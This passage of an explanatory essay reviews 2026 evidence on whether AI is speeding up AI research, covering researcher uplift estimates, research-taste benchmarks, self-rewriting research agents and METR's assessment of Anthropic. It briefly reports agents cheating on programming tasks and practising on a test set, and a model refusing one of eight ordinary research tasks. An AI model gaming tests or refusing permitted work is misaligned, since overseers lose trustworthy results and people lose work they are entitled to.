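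Some of the code may also have little value. Nate Rush, one of the leaders of METR's first trial, told Kwa that he was concluding too much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". A 2.5-fold increase would mean an uplift of about 1.6 in the simple model.

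Readers who replied to Kwa made similar points. One who builds software with agents reported that good product ideas had become the bottleneck. He could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Another thought that most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code, which attract customers but do little for research.

That second reader also traced the disagreement to an assumption about how valuable the code is. Kwa assumes that people would not write so much code unless it were valuable, and so infers a large uplift. Someone who doubts that so much code can be that valuable could as easily infer that people are spending their time badly, since writing code with agents is fun and colleagues can see the result. Kwa accepts that this happens but expects the effect to be secondary. After allowing for the objections, his central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

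One inexpensive test proposed in the discussion is for Anthropic to take large samples of old and new code and have a model delete every line it can without changing what the programs do. Comparing the share of lines left in each sample would show how much of the rise in code is padding.

### How large the uplift probably is

For Anthropic's researchers in the spring of 2026, the evidence fits an uplift of about 1.5 to 4, and between 2 and 3 seems most likely. Rush's assumptions give the low end, and the staff poll gives the high end. An uplift of 1 or less, as in METR's first trial, is hard to reconcile with the employment study or with developers who now refuse to work without AI.

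The strongest reason to think the true uplift is lower than the poll's figure comes from Anthropic. In April it said AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Pace depends on computing power as well as labour, so researcher uplift could still be more than 2. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which a company's pace rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55 if its computing power stays the same. Under that rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and the poll's figure of 4 makes it 2.1 times as fast. A fourfold uplift is therefore hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, unless the rule gives labour too much weight.

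The poll could also underestimate the speedup, because it left out work that people would not have attempted without AI, some of which must be useful. People who have delegated most of their coding for a year may no longer have a good sense of how long it used to take, so their guesses could be too high or too low.

The uplift had probably grown by autumn, since both the models and the tools for managing agents had improved, but the 45-fold figure cannot show by how much. In the simple model, it implies an uplift of 6.7, which would make progress almost three times faster under Greenblatt's rule. Yet in August, halfway through the quarter the figure covers, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Much of the extra code must therefore contribute little to research. A time-use survey would help show how much, because the model's results for that quarter are consistent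 with researchers spending anywhere from 4% of their time coding to almost all of it.

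## Can AI systems do research, or only the engineering?

The main objection to the idea that AI will soon drive its own development is that people still choose which problems to work on. A model that codes and runs experiments well is still an assistant if someone has to tell it what is worth investigating. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that people keep this role for now. The disagreement is about how long that will last and how much it matters in the meantime.

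Mahajan and colleagues' *TastyBench* (2025) divides research taste into strategic taste, which means choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which means deciding how to approach it. A person may have one without the other. For example, a doctoral student may design a good experiment years before being able to tell which questions deserve one. Most of the experiments that companies and researchers published in 2026 test either tactical taste or just the ability to reach a goal, because both are far easier to score than strategic taste.

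### Reaching a goal that people have set

Anthropic asks every model it releases to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and each faster version has to pass a fixed set of correctness tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original program 4 times faster.

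Speed-ups multiply, so a factor of 52 is like making the code four times faster nearly three times in a row, with the later rounds coming after the easiest savings have gone. But the factor depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The human comparison also covers only eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a month. The comparison between models is more useful, because newer ones did far better than older ones on the same task. The task requires little research taste, since timing the code is enough to tell whether each idea worked.

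The study of weak models supervising strong ones, also from April 2026, left much more to the agents. The task stands in for a problem people may face later, training an AI system that knows more than its teachers. A small model labels examples, such as by marking the better of two chatbot replies, and gets many of them wrong. A larger model then learns from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method closes, where 0% means the larger model does no better than the small one and 100% means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

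*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares AI agents with human researchers. Two of the team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings in a forum, and closed 97%. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

The contest was less even than those figures suggest. Two people working eight hours a day put in about 112 hours in a week, so the agents had roughly seven times as long, and they started with the researchers' code. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede let them practise on the test set. Results on new kinds of data are more informative. The agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where it still doubled the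 human baseline. Their second-best method closed 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The company's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, it was one that had closed 78% of the gap on the small models. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's own judgements was too crude. One failed trial is weak evidence against the agents' other methods, although Wen and colleagues also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

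A later study had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistakes. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the unfinished model's gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten faults, but the trial shows that agents' work can carry over to a frontier model.

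In both studies people chose the problem, and in the April study they chose it because it had a single objective score. They also gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached about three times the human score, rather than four.

By August, human direction seemed to add less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for fixing one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one. That comparison favours the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault and saw a score after each, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. But giving agents a researcher's idea as a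 starting point brought no measurable benefit over letting them choose their own approach, in a comparison of 30 runs of each. Every run began with a survey of the published literature, so the agents still had people's ideas to draw on.

### Deciding what to try next

Day-to-day research is a long series of smaller decisions about what to do next. Anthropic tested how well AI models make these decisions, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had started on an unproductive detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, over the researcher 51% of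 the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

The 64% figure cannot show that the model has better judgement than the researcher, because it covers only moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. Even if two researchers were equally good, the second would usually seem to have better judgement if we looked only at moments when the first chose badly.

To check whether a Claude judge simply favours Claude, Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is reassuring. This result also helps estimate how a model would do if it made all the decisions. If a researcher goes wrong at one decision in ten, a model that has the better idea at 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would have the better idea at about 24% of all decisions. The researcher would have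 to go wrong at more than two decisions in three before the model had the better idea more than half the time.

That calculation is rough, because neither set includes ordinary decisions that were neither good nor bad. The judge also knew how the human choice had worked out, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This hindsight probably exaggerated the difference between the two sets, by favouring the model where the researcher had failed and counting against it where the researcher had succeeded. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 of them, so each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A model with this record would be useful to a researcher who already suspects that something has gone wrong, but it would be a poor replacement for one who is doing well.

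Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided the hindsight problem by running the experiments that models proposed. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI development and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. In an example task that they published but did not use, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from raw web pages in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text well in all nine.

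The model under test never writes or runs the experiment's code, so its taste can be judged separately from its coding skill. It describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

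The score compares how much computing the model and a human expert need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That score covers seven of the eight tasks, because the model refused to attempt the other one. Each of the model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

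This is the strongest evidence that models can do more than engineering. The coding agent was the same for everyone, so Opus 5.5 must have got its advantage from choosing better experiments or learning more from them. The computing budget was also limited, so the model could not win simply by trying everything.

The reported trend depends on the measure. Efficiency with computing doubled about every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result, relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate. The two measures probably differ because progress slows late in an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few hundredths of a point, a model with slightly better ideas can save many hours while finishing only slightly ahead.

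The models were still worse than the strongest human experts at deciding which results to trust, which is part of research taste. The experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had the rule when they did the tasks, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model compares with them. The test is still relevant because researchers at the frontier usually have to invent their own measure of progress.

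Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They found no major component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published techniques, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a known technique. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor test of originality.

### Agents that rewrite their own method

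A rule for choosing the next experiment can also be written as code, which an AI system can then try to improve. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues did this at the company Weco AI and reported it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). A research agent consists of a model and surrounding code that determines which earlier attempt to build on, what to put in the model's prompt and which result to submit. The researchers let an AI system rewrite only this code and kept the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the same.

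In each round, an editing agent proposed a rewrite. The rewritten agent then worked through a fixed set of AI development tasks, with a fixed amount of money for each, and was graded on data it never saw. The rewrite became the version to edit in the next round only if its grade beat the best so far. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years.

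Some of the changes resemble lessons that a human researcher might learn. The original agent always refined its highest-scoring solution. The final one divides its attempts among five strategies, such as conservative edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution in case the current one can no longer improve it. It also works from short summaries instead of its full history, which leaves more money for further attempts.

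The gains carried over to new tasks. On four outside benchmarks that had not influenced the rewriting, the final agent matched or beat the commercial agent. One benchmark involved speeding up or improving the core of a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem not found in the original tasks. On two of the four, however, a version from halfway through the run did better than the final one. On a separate set of programming tasks, the final agent cheated in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original agent, although nobody had selected for less cheating.

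"Agents that rewrite themselves" is a generous description, because the editor throughout the run was Weco's human-built agent, which used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 and did not change. People also wrote the tasks and the grading rule. Srikanth and colleagues then gave the editor's job to an improved agent and compared it with the human-built one. After three runs each, the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, a result they call inconclusive. The experiment therefore shows that an AI system can improve a research method, but not that the improved method is better at finding further improvements.

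### Choosing the problem

None of these experiments asked a model to decide what deserved study. A few others come closer, and models do noticeably worse on them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Most models did little better than chance, though with only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

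Human judgment is itself an unreliable standard, since researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time before they talked to each other. The 77% applies to the clearer cases, which Baig and colleagues obtained by having researchers discuss their disagreements, keeping only strong preferences and dropping pairs with similar scores. On questions where experts disagree this much, nobody can confidently say that a model has chosen badly.

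METR tested judgement in a different way in November 2026, as part of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which largely means deciding what to measure. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task whose answer a program cannot check.

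The clearest separation between designing a study and choosing its question comes from political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared these with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all frontier models released in 2026 produced better designs than his. The graders still found most of the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. Here too, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good, so Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful target in their field.

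### Is taste just another skill?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes or solving linguistic riddles, which models failed at for a time and then became good at. The trend in its next-step test fits this, as does the sudden improvement in political science designs. Jaffe and Sherburn add that companies may not yet be training directly for taste, so there could be easy gains left. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who has co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, thinks solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refining (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Der Spiegel).

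The opposing view is that models are learning the parts of research that are easy to score, which do not include choosing a problem. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs many attempts with quick, reliable scores, while a research direction may take a year to produce results. Even then, it is hard to know whether another direction would have been better. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where results are easiest to verify. They treat deciding what is worth evaluating as a separate problem that better checking does not solve.

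Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. He considers verification the real gap, because a system that cannot check whether its own work is good may stop improving after the first round.

On *TASTE*, the strongest models were not clearly better at judging proposals, which suggests that taste does not come automatically with general ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, even though both were at the frontier on tests of agents' practical work. Progress also looks slow on predicting experimental results, an important part of tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn described finished experiments to models, without the results, and asked them to predict the scores. The models had closed about half the distance between a naive guess and the best possible prediction,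 and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. For strategic taste, then, the evidence better supports the view that models lag on whatever is hard to score. For tactical taste, *TasteVal* shows that a model can already beat good researchers on well-defined problems.

Anthropic has another argument, which would make strategic taste less important. It points out that ideas like the Transformer, the design that all current frontier models use, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions while it does the rest. Anthropic also argues that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor taste, because agents could find by brute force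 the ideas that a gifted researcher would reach by intuition.

One reply is that counting steps is a poor way to measure their importance. The Transformer was one idea, and years of incremental work have depended on it. A laboratory that automated every small step could still be refining a design it should replace. Jaffe and Sherburn raise a related concern about their own results. Models have advanced on these tasks mainly by tuning and moderately adapting known techniques, and progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

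Brute force also works only where experiments are quick and need little compute. In the weak-to-strong study a training run took less than two hours, and in the August study about half an hour on one chip. Nobody can try 150 versions of a frontier training run. People have to guess from small experiments which ideas will work at full scale, and one such guess went wrong in the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Using more agents does not necessarily produce better ideas either. *rTaste* (2026), which had models propose inexpensive experiments and ran them all, found that a team of agents did not on average propose measurably better experiments than a single agent.

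These replies only partly refute Anthropic's argument. Much of AI development is incremental, and models can now do a good deal of it, including, on a small scale, choosing experiments. That is enough to speed up research that people direct. The fact that people still choose the problems is therefore a strong objection to the claim that full recursive self-improvement has arrived, but a weak one to the claim that AI is accelerating AI research.

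Choosing which problems to work on may also become a tighter constraint as the rest of research gets faster. Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas and projects among staff who work with its most capable models, far more than the company can pursue. When experiments take less human effort but compute is still scarce, a bad choice of problem wastes more compute.

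## Has AI made AI progress measurably faster?

If AI is speeding up its own development, models should be improving at an increasing rate. Checking this requires a measure of capability that stays comparable for years. No single benchmark provides one, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on any fixed test, which then can't measure further progress.

A capability index gets round this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's public index combined 37 of them when Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reviewed the evidence in the spring of 2026. An index of this kind treats each model as having an unknown ability and each benchmark as having an unknown difficulty. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores, using a formula such as:

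score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *k* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a *k* of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 73%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 95%. Each model is ten points more able than the last, but the final step adds only seven percentage points to the score. When scores are close to 100%, a small error in the score therefore causes a large error in the estimated ability.

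On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 points and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154, so the frontier rose by about 17 points a year. Acceleration would make this line steeper, but the slope also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agentic work, while mathematics largely determines the top scores on Epoch AI's index. If a company's models suddenly got better at coding, its line could therefore steepen on AECI but hardly change on Epoch AI's index.

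### The speed-up of 2024

Even a real acceleration is hard to explain, because AI companies buy more chips, hire more people and adopt new methods at the same time. AI labour cannot account for one large acceleration that has already happened. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. At that time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

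Epoch AI connects the break with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. In three of the four capability measures it tested, reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Within the same few months, companies were both training models differently and giving them more computing time per answer, so the dates alone can't separate the effects of these changes.

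So progress can nearly double in speed with almost no help from AI. Showing that AI caused a later acceleration requires ruling out the other inputs as the cause, and only the companies have detailed records of those inputs.

### The public trends

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months in METR's original data (growth of roughly 3.3 times a year) and has doubled about every four months since 2024 (roughly 8 times a year). Exponential growth counts as steady progress on this measure, and progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter.

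The estimated doubling time is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied annual growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. The models were the same, but the revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

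*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted that the fast pace would fade in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of companies' spending on compute, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it makes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The slowdown had not arrived by November, at least on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's update that month.

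That update had to include much longer tasks because the models' time horizons were exceeding the longest tasks in the set. In the spring, Todd had estimated a time horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, when the longest task took 30 hours. METR relies on estimates of how long people would need for the new tasks, so the newest part of the trend is based on less certain data than the rest.

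Automatic scoring also overstates what the models can do. METR found in March that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, according to its *Notes*. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 40-hour horizon can replace a person for a week. It matters less for whether progress is accelerating, because a constant gap between passing the tests and doing good work would not change the trend.

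As of August 2026, Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up, but Anthropic's own index showed one beginning with Mythos Preview in April. According to Todd, that model represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three months counting to its expected full release.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare Mythos with different sets of models. As a reader pointed out to Todd, both use the same data from Anthropic, but one compares Mythos only with earlier Claude models, while the other also includes models from OpenAI and Google. Outside analysts made the broader comparison by converting Mythos's score to Epoch AI's scale, where it fell on the existing trend. Mythos was thus a large jump for Anthropic but an ordinary advance for the industry, as one would expect if Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. If the industry gains 17 points a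 year, a company that starts five points behind and catches up within a year gains 22 points, about 1.3 times the industry's pace, even if research hasn't sped up anywhere.

### Was Mythos just a bigger model?

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic used an unusual amount of compute to train Mythos. Todd noted that it cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company can't multiply its training budget by five every few months, so such a jump only brings forward progress that would have come later. Todd thought that this or chance was the most plausible explanation. AI assistance seemed too weak to be the cause, because Mythos implied progress at three times the usual speed, and Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold increase in its researchers' productivity would not have doubled that speed.

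Todd also said the matter would be settled by whether the next one or two big models were above the old trend too. A single large training run should produce one step up, followed by the old slope or a flatter one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that in November the public models alone were still consistent with a single step, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. With them included, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9 times.

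Part of that rise could come from dating the models inconsistently. If older models enter the series at their release dates but an unreleased model enters months before the public would have seen it, recent progress looks faster than it was. For example, if the unreleased model enters three months early, the last 12 months would contain 15 months' worth of progress, and a steady pace would look like an acceleration of 1.25 times.

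The stronger argument against the bigger-model explanation comes from METR, which saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. An unusually large training run may still explain some of the jump at Mythos, but it is a poor explanation for the acceleration over the whole year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes their methods in detail. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed the team scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a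 future model. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, like those in benchmarks. The baseline is demanding because it begins just before the break in Epoch AI's index, after which the industry was already moving faster.

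The main published evidence is Anthropic's index. METR estimates that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval comes from one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is the same catching up that made Mythos look so impressive. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to real capability and the 1.4 too low. Todd's observation that Anthropic used to lag on Epoch AI's index supports the first explanation, but not strongly enough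 to dismiss the second.

The redacted evidence, which includes most of what METR found most informative, covers key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not settle the question, since METR says much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations" and left researchers at both organisations quite uncertain. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

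Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It has an interest in keeping its access to companies, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could jeopardise it. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR has also criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions and had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". According to Mowshowitz, the speed-up result also seems to have surprised METR's own staff, so they were probably not just finding what they expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

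Anthropic also does not appear to have been pushing for a high number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that the speed-up was below two. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and remarked that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

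Even without the redacted evidence, the published figures support the conclusion that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on well-specified tasks, since every analysis METR reported gave a figure above 1. The figures support a doubling much less firmly, because some of the estimates are well below 2. They don't show whether the models have improved as quickly at open-ended work, where METR's November tests found them weaker.

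### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that this guess implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This matches attributing 80% of a doubling to AI in multiplicative terms, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

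The reasons behind the 80% are among the redactions, but one can check whether it is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this by working backwards from the doubling. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. If each used to contribute half of the growth, methods must now improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
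2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work has increased, it must have increased by the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten.

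An uplift of ten is far above the two to three that best fitted the evidence on Anthropic's researchers in the spring. Cotra cites informal reports from staff who put their uplift at about twelve in support of the higher figure. But staff have overestimated their uplift before, and reaching ten would have required a three- to fivefold rise in about half a year. That may have happened, given how quickly the models improved. The other possibility is that something besides AI contributed more than METR thinks.

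METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute used for experiments as another possible cause. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for those tests. Tadepalli estimates that, after allowing for this extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

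In Cotra's model, the uplift researchers need depends heavily on how much compute they have for experiments. If methods are improving two and a half times as fast and only labour has changed, they need an uplift of about 6. If compute for experiments has also grown to twice what the old trend predicted, they need an uplift of only about 3, which is close to the estimates for the spring. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and does not observe it. Davidson disagrees, writing in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that growth in compute has not accelerated and only labour has.

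The disagreement is partly about how to divide the credit between AI and compute. Suppose Anthropic doubled its compute for experiments because agents had made it possible to run twice as many. The extra chips would have been much less useful without the agents, which in turn needed the chips to run the additional experiments. Tadepalli counts the chips' contribution separately. Someone who compared Anthropic's pace with what it would have been without the agents would attribute much of that contribution to AI. Tadepalli's method is more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict compute.

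Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration needs another explanation for it. Davidson notes that if researchers' efforts did not increase much, progress must have become easier for a given amount of effort, as seems to have happened with reinforcement learning. That kind of luck lasted through 2024 and could have continued. But it is hard to see why AI assistance would have had little effect at a company where Claude takes a substantial part in over 90% of the measured work. AI probably accounts for a large part of Anthropic's acceleration, though 80% is near the top of the plausible range unless the redacted evidence is very strong.

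None of this requires AI to work alone. METR reports that AI working without people cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though the researchers it interviewed described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### Google DeepMind finds no acceleration

A month before METR's assessment, Google had reached the opposite conclusion about itself. In its chapter on loss of control, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The qualification "end-to-end" is important because it refers to the whole process that leads to a better model, not just to writing code.

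Google based the first finding on an internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. This is the bigger-model explanation again. METR checked that explanation against Anthropic's records, but no outsider has done the same at Google. One model above the trend is also too little evidence to distinguish a bigger investment from the start of a steeper trend.

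For the second finding, Google counted changes to its code. The share that agents made without a person steering or contributing rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. This measure is much stricter than the usual one, which counts how much of the code AI typed. By the usual measure, AI already writes most of Google's production code. Google's figure also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, because that estimate covers work other than coding and allows for human supervision.

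The increase is rapid in relative terms, but its direct effect would be small. If every change took the same effort and agents' changes took people no time, a share of 11.9% would let Google's engineers get about 14% more done, compared with 8% at a share of 7.5%. Their output would then have risen only about 5% between April and September, and the effect on research as a whole would be smaller because research involves more than coding. AI also helps people with the other 88% of changes, which probably matters more, but the count of agents' changes doesn't include that help.

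In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term in its weak sense, for AI that helps build its successors. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October findings can both be true, because AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace, and AI may now supply much of that effort. In that case, the index would have flattened without AI. Its steady trend shows that progress has not sped up, but doesn't measure AI's share of that progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant a different quantity, such as how often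 a company releases models, which can rise while each model improves by less. He was also speaking two months after the period covered by Google's figures for code, when the tools were changing quickly.

The two accounts of Argon are harder to reconcile. If Argon is one of the recent gains Kavukcuoglu meant, he gave AI a leading part in a result that Google had credited to compute and organisation in its safety report. The settings also encourage different answers, because reporting a large acceleration in a safety report would raise questions about what safeguards the company owed, while self-improvement sounds like an advantage in an interview about new products. The October findings deserve more weight because they come with measurements and the interview doesn't. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is a reason not to treat them as Google's settled view.

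### If the acceleration were small, or late

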